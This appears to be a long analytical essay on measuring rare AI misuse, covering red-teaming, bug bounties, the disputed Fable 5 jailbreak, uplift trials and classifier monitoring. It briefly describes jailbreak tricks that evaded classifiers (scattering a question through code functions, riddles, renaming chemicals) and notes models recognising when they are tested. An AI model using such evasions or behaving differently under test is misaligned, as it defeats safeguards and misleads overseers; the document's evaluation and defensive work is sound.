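A developer could check the shape of the tail before trusting the line, but Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, found that this takes a lot of data. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to make extremely toxic answers much more common relative to moderately toxic ones. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank by a factor of 30 and was negligible. The pilot estimate, which used the 100 most toxic answers, had passed a standard test of fit. Jones and colleagues assume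 the shape instead of estimating it, but ten points are too few to show whether the assumption is wrong.

Zhou's larger experiment gives the assumption some indirect support. After he rescaled the toxicity scores to remove a distortion near their maximum, all four models had tails close to the Gumbel type or slightly lighter. Lighter tails would make a forecast too high. But he measured how toxic the answers were, not how likely each query was to produce a harmful one, so the result may not apply to those probabilities.

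### Approaching a rare event in steps

Other methods work towards the rare behaviour in stages instead of extrapolating. A developer tests a batch of random prompts, keeps the worst tenth, and generates variations that are at least as bad. It repeats the process with those variations until it reaches the behaviour in question. If that takes six rounds, a random prompt has about a one-in-a-million chance (one tenth to the sixth power) of producing the behaviour, although the developer has tested only a few thousand prompts.

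Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 tests. Their method needs only the model's answers, so outsiders can use it. They looked for extremely long or repetitive answers, not misuse. The prompts came from a mathematical procedure for combining pieces of text. The probabilities apply only to prompts generated that way, and Eshra and colleagues say the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

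These methods can also fail without any sign that they have failed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several of them on very small models, for outputs with known probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none for the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities. Which method was best depended on how much worse underestimates were considered than overestimates. For catastrophic misuse, a developer would probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

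### From harmful text to real misuse

These results all involve far fewer queries than a popular model receives. Jones and colleagues forecast no more than 1,000 times beyond their sample sizes, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require generating a billion queries. They expect the method to extend to larger deployments with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and the WildChat errors appeared when extrapolating by a factor of eight.

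Williams and colleagues recommend that developers check their forecasts by stating before release the rates of bad behaviour they expect, then comparing them with what users encounter. This works best for failures common enough to count. If a harm is forecast to occur once a century, five years without a case would hardly show whether the forecast was right or ten times too high. The chance of seeing no case would be about 95% if the forecast were right and over 99% if it were ten times too high.

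The forecasts also assume that the sampled queries come from the same source as those sent after launch. In the experiment on dangerous substances, one set of instructions produced all 100,000 queries for each substance, so the sample and the larger set were alike by design. Past use or a small beta test could supply realistic samples for ordinary failures, but a vetted preview would contain few of the queries that real misusers send.

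Even if a forecast accurately predicts how often a model will produce harmful text, it doesn't measure how much harm will follow. An answer that contains the right keyword may be useless to someone without materials or training, and some of it may be available in a library. The harm may also be minor, as with one of the 313 requests that Angell and colleagues used, which was for help posting fake reviews of a rival bar. But harm can also come from answers that no judge would flag, as with the group in Yemen that split its missile work across many sessions. Angell and colleagues tested only single requests and single answers, so their method as it stands would miss a project like that.

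Finally, Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers don't adapt. Real attackers can repeat a promising query, reword it and share it. A query that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 tries. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better, and may find kinds of queries that no random sample would contain.

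## Can expert attackers and controlled trials find what ordinary use does not?

Instead of waiting for a misuser to join a preview, a developer can ask someone to behave like one. In directed testing, experts or automated attackers deliberately search for harmful behaviour in the system. When a developer tells a tester to try to get help with a weapon, the attempt rate is 100%, so it doesn't matter that perhaps one member of the public in a million would try. The result depends on the tester's skill, how much time they have and whether they look in the right place.

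Suppose a good tester has a 5% chance of finding a particular weakness in a model on each try. If the tries are independent, 60 of them give a 95% chance of finding it. By contrast, a preview of 3,000 randomly chosen users has a 0.3% chance of including even one person with a motive shared by one user in a million. But the 5% applies only to testers who try the right kind of attack, so more tries won't help if none of them thinks of it.

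Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe this mathematically. They place all dangers on one scale of severity and assume that a test can detect only dangers the system really has. The most severe danger that the tests detect is then a lower bound on how dangerous the system is. How far the bound falls short depends on the sensitivity r, the rate at which tests detect danger at each level of the scale:

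chance of finding nothing above level y = e^(−A)

A is the area under the curve of r between y and the system's true level. If the true level is 8 and the tests have a sensitivity of 0.5 per level, A between levels 5 and 8 is 1.5, so there is a 22% chance that the tests find nothing above level 5. Doubling the sensitivity cuts this to 5%. If no tests exist above level 5, A is zero and the tests are certain to find nothing there. Bova and colleagues concede that sensitivity would usually be difficult to measure accurately, so the formula is probably better for comparing testing plans than for calculating how much risk remains.

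### Attempts, success and damage

For judging tests, it helps to count attempts instead of users, which splits expected harm into three terms:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

To find out how much of this harm the AI system adds, the developer has to subtract what the same people would have achieved without it. If the system doesn't change how many people try or how much damage a success does:

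added harm = attempts × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI) × damage per success

For example, if criminals attempt a $1 million fraud 1,000 times a year and an AI system raises their success rate from 1% to 2%, it adds $10 million of harm a year. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, the added harm could range from $1 million to $100 million, and even perfect testing of the system wouldn't narrow that range.

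To succeed, an attacker usually has to get harmful help from the system and then act on it. Red-teaming, in which testers attack the system, mainly measures whether attackers can get that help. Controlled trials, which compare people who have the system with people who don't, mainly measure what people can do with the help they get.

| Quantity | Small preview | Red-teaming | Controlled trial |
|---|---|---|---|
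| Number of attempts | only if attempts are common | no | no |
| Chance of getting harmful help | rarely | yes, for the attacks tried | partly |
| Chance of doing harm with that help | no | rarely | partly, on safe substitute tasks |
| Damage per success | no | no | no |

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teaming usually ends as soon as harmful text appears. Nobody then learns whether a user could have acted on the text. Red-team reports also rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could have done with a web search, so they usually leave out the success rate without AI.

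### An invited group and an open one

Anthropic ran two large searches for weaknesses in its Constitutional Classifiers, one in 2024 and one in early 2025. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes these as safety classifiers that follow a list of principles about what the model may and may not discuss. In both searches, Anthropic was most interested in universal jailbreaks, single techniques that unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

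The first search was a private bounty, which paid invited testers for successful attacks. Anthropic reported that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months and that none found a universal jailbreak. The second was a public demonstration, open to attack for about a week in February 2025. Its 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

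The open group had one success in 3,700 hours and the invited group had none in 3,000, but this difference could be due to chance. By the rule of three, the invited group's result is consistent with a rate of up to one success per 1,000 hours, which is well above the open group's observed rate. If both groups had a true rate of one success per 3,700 hours, the invited group would have had a 44% chance of finding nothing.

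The invited testers attacked an early version of the system that also refused many harmless requests, while the public attacked a later version that refused fewer. The difference in results could therefore come from the system, the people or luck. Still, a week of public access showed that universal jailbreaks were possible, while someone relying only on the private bounty might have thought they were out of reach.

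Anthropic later gave participants in another bounty early access to its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. Such a bounty is also a limited preview, except that the developer pays users to attack the system. The developer can learn much more about its safeguards this way than from an ordinary preview of the same size.

### Claude Fable 5 before its release

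Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, went to a small number of trusted partners in a limited preview. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* credited it with the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that passed risky cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic relied on directed testing to justify this public release.

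The system card that Anthropic published with the models describes tests by several groups:

| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 100,000 attempts | no universal jailbreak, two that worked on one task each |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | no successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | a few hours, then about two days | answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
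| Trajectory Labs | mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | at least ten days | one working browser exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | no harmful answers to single questions |

Anthropic estimated that the 100,000 attempts in the public bounty took on the order of 1,000 hours. The claim that Fable 5 withstood 1,000 hours of outside attack is based on this estimate, but the attackers were targeting an older model. That model had the same main classifier and a second detector trained separately for it. Anthropic acknowledges that the two models' safeguards were similar but not identical.

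The private bounty did use Fable 5, but it was much smaller. Anthropic didn't report how many hours it involved. If the submissions took as long as the attempts in the public bounty, 2,000 of them would take about 20 hours.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had the most worrying results. Within a few hours, its testers developed a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack in a row, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute was still testing the model and improving the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model. It warned that the time it needed should not be used to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind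 of test.

The unnamed partner and the institute tested the same final safeguards and got very different results on single questions. The partner used jailbreaks that were already public, and Fable 5 resisted all of them. The institute developed its own jailbreaks and succeeded within hours. The partner's result is therefore good evidence that Fable 5 could resist people who copy known attacks, but little evidence about whether it could resist people who can invent new ones.

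Anthropic also used an automated attacker, built from a version of Claude that doesn't refuse harmful requests. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short offensive tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. Models of this strength could usually complete each of the tasks, so the drop mostly reflects better safeguards rather than a weaker model. This improvement would have been hard to detect in an ordinary preview, which would have contained few or no such attempts.

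None of these groups found a universal jailbreak. Quartz (2026) reported a broader version of the claim, in which Anthropic cited thousands of hours of testing by the US government, the UK institute and other organisations. The claim is consistent with the institute's success, because the jailbreak it found didn't unblock most cyber tasks. But a reader who saw only the phrase "no universal jailbreak" could easily have assumed that expert attackers had failed entirely. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top experts.

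### The Amazon report

On Thursday 11 June, two days after the release, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

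The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this a minor bypass. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block some probably harmless work as a safety margin, and in its view the bypass had reached only work within that margin.

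In terms of the decomposition, Anthropic argued that the bypass barely changed an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker could get the same help from an older model, the difference between the success rates with and without Fable 5 would be close to zero, and so would the added harm.

US officials took a more serious view and told Anthropic that the models posed a national security threat, although a source at the company told Axios that they gave no further details. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Another official said other models weren't a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. This suggests that the officials cared less about the particular vulnerabilities than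 about what a determined attacker might get from such a capable model next.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the severity of the bypass contested and argued that the government needed a standing process for judging such cases.

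Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most specific evidence in the dispute, and it makes the company's view more plausible than the officials' unexplained warning. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and also showed Moussouris the report. The company also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Their agreement would be strong evidence in the company's favour, but it is known only from Anthropic's account.

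Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator separately claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted examples of what he said were its answers on sensitive subjects. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. This disagreement was also about whether getting a model to answer a forbidden question is enough to count as a failure.

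A shared scale of severity could make these arguments easier to settle. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale that runs from 0 to 4. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero overall. In one of the draft's examples, a model discovers Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. The discovery would have been serious before anyone knew of the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

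If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon bypass would score at or near zero on this scale. An official worried about the next bypass might not be reassured. CNAS proposed fairly similar criteria but wanted government agencies to reproduce and judge each jailbreak, which would avoid leaving the decision to the company whose product is at stake.

The Amazon report doesn't contradict the bounty results, because neither side claimed that Amazon had found a universal jailbreak. But it shows how much a test's result depends on what counts as a success. The bounty rewarded attackers for completing offensive tasks, so a technique that produced only routine defensive work might never have counted. Yet that technique led to the model being taken offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic has since trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms.

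### What 1,000 hours can rule out

If testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that they find fewer than one every 333 hours. That limit is weak for a public product, because if 10,000 people each spent an hour attacking the system after launch, they would find about 30 at that rate. Even one might do serious damage if its finder shared it.

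Even this limit assumes that every hour of testing has the same independent chance of success, which is doubtful because attackers build on what they have learned. Suppose a jailbreak takes one expert 40 hours of continuous work. If 500 people spend two hours each, they'll never find it, while 25 experts who spend 40 hours each could all find it, even though both groups work 1,000 hours in total. Anthropic estimated that the public bounty's 100,000 attempts took an average of 36 seconds each, which suggests that many were quick tries.

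Attackers also differ in skill. CNAS cites two results from the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak of one of its systems in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, while the UK institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Some of the gap probably reflects differences between the systems' safeguards, but the institute's specialists probably also achieve more in an hour than an average bounty participant does.

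Hours spent by different people may overlap too. If a hundred testers begin with the same well-known tricks, they spend most of their time repeating what others have tried, so the effective number of hours is smaller than the total. The same problem arises when counting many conversations from one preview user.

Participants in the bounty also couldn't use highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the system blocked them, as real attackers could. But the testers may have been much more skilled than most people who attack a chatbot, so the limit of one per 333 hours could overstate the average attacker's success rate. It could still greatly understate the success rate of the best attackers, whom a developer worried about catastrophic misuse has to plan for.

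Applying the rule to Fable 5 gives a much weaker limit. If the private bounty took about 20 hours, its clean result is consistent with a jailbreak every seven hours. The developer can use the larger test on Opus 4.8 as supporting evidence, but it then has to argue that the two systems are similar enough, because the rule doesn't establish this.

Finally, the limit applies only to the kinds of harm that testers looked for. Anthropic says Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers aren't designed to catch fraud and scams unless they involve malware or another cyber element. However long testers attacked those classifiers, they would learn almost nothing about whether Fable 5 helps with romance scams, which would need a separate test.

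### A trial with novices

Once red-teamers have shown that a model gives harmful answers, a developer still needs to know whether those answers help anyone. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring this with an uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means the AI makes no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If nobody can complete the task without AI but some people can with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the system has given people a new capability.

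Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of this kind in biology with 153 novices, some of whom had help from language models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without AI. If the two groups were almost equal in size, these percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the AI would have seemed to help.

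By contrast, a statistical model of the individual tasks estimated a 1.4-fold uplift for a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from AI making people about a quarter less successful to making them more than two and a half times as successful. The uncertainty would grow over several tasks. If a project required three such tasks, each with the same uplift independently of the others, the estimate would become 2.7 and the interval would run from 0.4 to 18.

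The trial was too small to detect a modest effect. The following table uses the standard formula for comparing two percentages. It assumes that 6.6% of people succeed without AI and that researchers want an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference:

| True uplift | Success rate with AI | People needed in both groups together |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 9.2% | about 3,300 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | about 640 |
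| 3 times | 19.8% | about 200 |
| 5 times | 33% | about 70 |

A trial of 153 people could therefore have reliably detected an uplift of more than about threefold on the full sequence. Detecting a 1.4-fold uplift would have required as many people as a large preview, all doing laboratory work.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that studies should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and they give fivefold as an example. At the success rates in Hong and colleagues' trial, a study would need about 110 people to meet that standard for a fivefold uplift, and the trial had enough. Its result is good evidence that these models didn't make novices five times as likely to finish the sequence, but weak evidence that the models didn't help at all.

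Trials need more participants when success without AI is rare. If only 1 novice in 1,000 could complete a task unaided, a trial would need almost 10,000 people for a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift. The most dangerous tasks are probably ones that very few people can complete, so controlled trials, much like small previews, can have too few participants to detect rare outcomes. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring progress on easier intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did with individual tasks, but they then have to argue that progress on those steps predicts success on the whole task.

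Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to use safe tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on these substitutes doesn't always predict what people would do in reality. They want researchers to check first that results on one safe task predict results on similar tasks.

The trial is also limited by its age, because Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025 and models have since become much more capable. Anthropic (2026) judged that Mythos 5 could save even experts substantial time on known chemical and biological weapons, and that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced groups. This judgment concerns a newer model and people with far more training, so it doesn't directly contradict the trial. But it means that a developer can't use the trial's result as evidence that a 2026 model is safe, especially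 when experts use it.

Large trials can take months to plan, run and analyse, by which time developers may have released several new models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary benchmarks and running a new trial only when the prediction is worrying. This would first require many reliable trials on older models. Vaccaro and colleagues found that most existing trials had too few participants, lacked a proper comparison group or used methods that made them hard to compare.

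### Less time for outside testers

Directed testing works better when testers have time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that sustained work with the two governments' testers uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations could. Anthropic also gave those testers its classifiers' scores, which showed how close an attack had come to succeeding. This help, which members of the public don't get, partly makes up for the testers' smaller numbers.

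In 2026 many outside testers had much worse conditions. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they now got days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Several testers often share one connection that accepts a limited number of requests, so they can run out before they finish. A developer who reports that outside experts found nothing should therefore also report how much time and access the experts had.

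Harder tests are expensive to build. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a realistic new cybersecurity test would require unpublished software vulnerabilities, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. Models have also become better at recognising when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is less reliable evidence of how they will behave afterwards.

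Access is usually voluntary, which gives developers influence over the people who check their work. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, said that testers "have to stay on their good side". *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Three months earlier, the same institute had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within hours and had not finished testing when the model went on sale.

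## Can a preview calibrate the monitoring used after launch?

Even if a preview contains no severe misuse, the developer may hope it will help catch misuse later. After launch, there are far more conversations than staff could read, so a monitor (usually a safety classifier) picks out suspicious ones for human reviewers to check. A preview lets the developer try the monitor on real conversations first.

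Three rates describe how well a monitor works:

- Sensitivity is the share of real misuse that the monitor flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its flags that turn out to be real misuse.

Precision depends on the other two rates and on how common misuse is. Let b be the base rate of misuse per conversation, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Out of N conversations, the monitor correctly flags N × b × s and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives:

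precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same monitor can look excellent or almost useless:

| Base rate per conversation | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.89% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.09% |

This monitor would reach a precision of 30%, like the confirmation rate in the DALL·E 2 preview, only if about 1 conversation in 2,100 involved misuse. A developer therefore can't assume that the precision it saw for common violations will hold for rare ones.

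### What harmless conversations can measure

Suppose 3,000 preview users each hold 50 harmless conversations. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 150 of these 150,000 conversations. The standard deviation of that count is about the square root of 150, or 12, so the 95% margin is about 24 flags either way. The developer could therefore estimate the false-positive rate to within roughly a sixth of its true value.

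That margin is too narrow if false flags cluster on a few people, such as virologists. By the design-effect formula, a correlation of 0.06 between one user's conversations would double the margin to about a third, which is still good enough for planning how many reviewers to hire.

The same preview can't be used to estimate the monitor's sensitivity, because there was no misuse for the monitor to detect. If misuse occurs in one conversation in a million, the expected number of cases in the preview is 0.15. Even a few cases wouldn't help much. If the monitor flagged all three of three cases, its sensitivity could still be as low as 37%. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity exceeds 90%, evaluators would need 29 cases, all flagged, and would have to find those cases without relying on the monitor.

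This imbalance can lead a developer to tune the monitor badly. Every false flag in a preview annoys a trusted user or wastes a reviewer's time, while a loss of sensitivity does no visible harm, so even a monitor that never flagged anything would appear to make no errors in this preview.

### The numbers on launch day

Suppose the system handles 100 million conversations a day after launch and one in a million is harmful. Of the 100 harmful conversations, the monitor flags 90. It also flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.09%, or one real case in every 1,100 flags. If each review takes five minutes, the developer needs more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days to check every flag.

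For half of the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million. A preview of 150,000 conversations is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if the monitor flagged none of them, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate would be 1 in 50,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, the monitor would produce 2,000 false flags a day after launch.

### Reducing the number of false flags

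One remedy is to have a slower, more accurate classifier recheck whatever the first one flags. If it keeps 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones, about 86 real cases and 1,000 false ones remain each day. Precision rises to about 8%, and a dozen reviewers can handle what remains. But the second classifier has to achieve that 1% on conversations that the first one wrongly flagged, and the preview provides only about 150 of these. Even if the second classifier correctly dismissed all of them, its error rate could still be 2%.

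*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system of this kind at Anthropic. The first stage was a linear probe, a classifier that needs very little compute and uses the internal activity of the model it protects. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and a weighted combination of the two scores determined whether to flag a query. The researchers ran the system for a month from December 2025 on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for a version from early 2025. If nearly all the queries were harmless, 0.05% is also roughly the false-positive rate, and 100 million queries a day would produce about 50,000 false flags.

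The probe's scores were less correlated with the second classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other. This matters because a second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

The experiments also show how much the false-positive rate depends on whose conversations the monitor reads. The researchers set two earlier systems to flag 0.1% of the public WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one flagged 0.073% and the other 0.038%. A rate measured on trusted users could be off by at least as much. A developer with an existing product can avoid some of this error by running a new monitor silently on that product's traffic, as Anthropic did, and so has less need of a preview for this purpose.

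Reviewers can also look for patterns across an account. Suppose the day's 100 million conversations come from 5 million accounts with 20 conversations each, and five of those accounts produce all 100 harmful ones. If reviewers check only accounts with at least three flags, they will almost certainly see all five misusers. If false flags are independent, they will also see about six honest users, so nearly half of the accounts they check will belong to misusers.

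However, false flags are rarely independent. If 1 user in 1,000 does legitimate work that triggers the monitor half the time, the overall false-positive rate could still be 0.1%. But nearly all of those 5,000 users would reach three flags, and precision would fall back to about 0.1%. A preview can help by revealing which honest users trigger repeated flags, so reviewers can learn to recognise their work. A preview is less helpful against misusers who spread their requests over many accounts.

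Checking for patterns also requires keeping records. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began requiring 30 days of data retention for all traffic to models of that strength, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and to identify false positives.

The third option is to set thresholds by severity. If a review costs $10, finding one real case among 1,100 flags costs about $11,000. That is worth spending to catch a misuse that does $50 million of damage, but not one that does $1,000. A developer can therefore accept very low precision for weapons assistance but demand much higher precision for spam.

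Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 work in a similar way. Anthropic divides requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as developing exploits, low-risk dual use such as scanning public systems, and benign use. The classifiers are meant to block the first two categories, but they also block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests as part of the safety margin described earlier. Wrongly blocking a request does less harm than an outright refusal would, because the user still gets an answer from a weaker model.

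### Planting simulated misuse

If the preview lacks real misuse, the developer can estimate the monitor's sensitivity by having staff or hired attackers write conversations that imitate misuse and mix them into the traffic without telling the reviewers. If the monitor flags 270 of 300 planted conversations, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

Planted cases can also test the reviewers, who may dismiss a real case after dismissing a thousand false flags in a row. If the monitor flags 90% of planted cases and reviewers recognise 80% of those, the whole process catches only 72%.

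The margin of 3.4 points accounts for chance, but not for differences between the planted cases and real attempts. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of blunt requests for help with a weapon but only 10% of projects split into innocent-looking pieces. If all the planted cases are blunt but half of the real ones are split, the test gives a sensitivity of 95% when the true figure is 52.5%. Planting ten times as many blunt requests would narrow the margin without correcting this error.

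Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work had not been used to train the classifiers, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The test was careful, but every case came from people Anthropic had asked to attack. Attackers had also found ways around the previous generation of classifiers. Some scattered a harmful question through the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model answer in riddles or call chemicals food flavourings. A test set written before anyone had thought of these tricks could not have shown that the classifiers would miss them.

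Estimates of the monitoring's sensitivity also depend on the attackers' skill. In the paid testing of an intermediate version, no participant found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside that programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A sensitivity estimate based on the paid participants' attacks would have been too high for attacks by such experts.

Once a system is widely available, outside reports offer another way to check the monitor. If other companies report 40 accounts for fraud and the monitor had already flagged 10 of them, its sensitivity to that kind of fraud is about 25%. These cases are real, but they include only fraud that somebody noticed. A small preview is unlikely to produce even one such report.

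### The BELLS study of misuse detectors

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, 2025) used a benchmark called BELLS to compare detectors on simulated misuse. They began with 990 prompts, divided equally into benign, borderline and harmful. The harmful prompts covered 11 categories, including fraud, hacking and weapons of mass destruction, with 30 prompts in each. They then made more than 5,000 disguised versions. Some used simple encodings, some wrapped the request in a story, and some came from an attacking model that kept rewording its request.

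In January and February 2025 they tested five specialised detectors and six general language models. They simply asked the general models whether each prompt was harmful. Some of the results were:

| Detector | Harmful, asked directly | Harmful, disguised | Benign but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
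| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

The first two column headings in the paper's overall table seem to be swapped, so the table here switches them. Both the paper's text and its breakdown by category show that LLM Guard caught almost no direct questions.

LLM Guard caught four in five requests disguised as jailbreaks but almost none of the same kinds of request in plain language. Its designers had focused on jailbreaks, so it had probably learned to recognize jailbreaks rather than harm. A developer would have estimated its sensitivity at about 80% by planting only jailbreaks, or near zero by planting only plain-language requests.

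Sensitivity also varied by subject. GPT-4 caught all the direct questions about weapons of mass destruction and 96.7% of those about fraud, but only 70% of those about disinformation. Despite the fraud figure, GPT-4 might have missed the dating-app studio, because BELLS contains only single prompts and the studio's messages looked harmless one at a time. Of the three kinds of disguised prompts, those from the attacking model are probably the closest to what a persistent human attacker would write. The general models did worst on these, but they made up only 60 of the 4,165 disguised harmful prompts.

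Unlike a preview, BELLS contains plenty of simulated misuse but only 330 benign prompts. LLM Guard flagged none of them, but its true false-positive rate could still be 0.9%, which would produce about 900,000 false flags a day among 100 million conversations. GPT-4's measured rate of 1.5% would produce 1.5 million. A developer could use a benchmark to estimate sensitivity and a preview to estimate the false-positive rate, provided that it tests the same monitor at the same threshold in both.

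The study has other limits. GPT-4 helped label the prompts, which may have given GPT-4 a slight advantage, and all the systems are now old. The researchers also had no access to the monitors that large AI companies use internally. Cunningham and colleagues' measurements partly fill this gap, but they come from the company that built the monitor.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, the company gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, in a programme called Project Glasswing, mainly to let defenders fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

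Anthropic still needed safeguards strong enough for a later public release, and it didn't plan to develop them mainly on Glasswing's participants. In the announcement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, it said it would launch new safeguards with an upcoming Opus model and refine them there, because that model would not "pose the same level of risk". Nine days later, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to everyone, with classifiers that blocked high-risk requests. It had also tried to reduce the model's cyber abilities during training.

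An example shows why this plan makes sense. Suppose the Opus model handles 10 million conversations a day and one in a million is attempted misuse. In a month there would be about 300 real attempts, and a monitor with 90% sensitivity would flag 270 of them. The developer could use those cases to train its classifiers and make its planted tests more realistic. The 30 attempts that got through would have had help only from Opus, the weaker model. A preview with 50 vetted organisations would probably contain no attempts.

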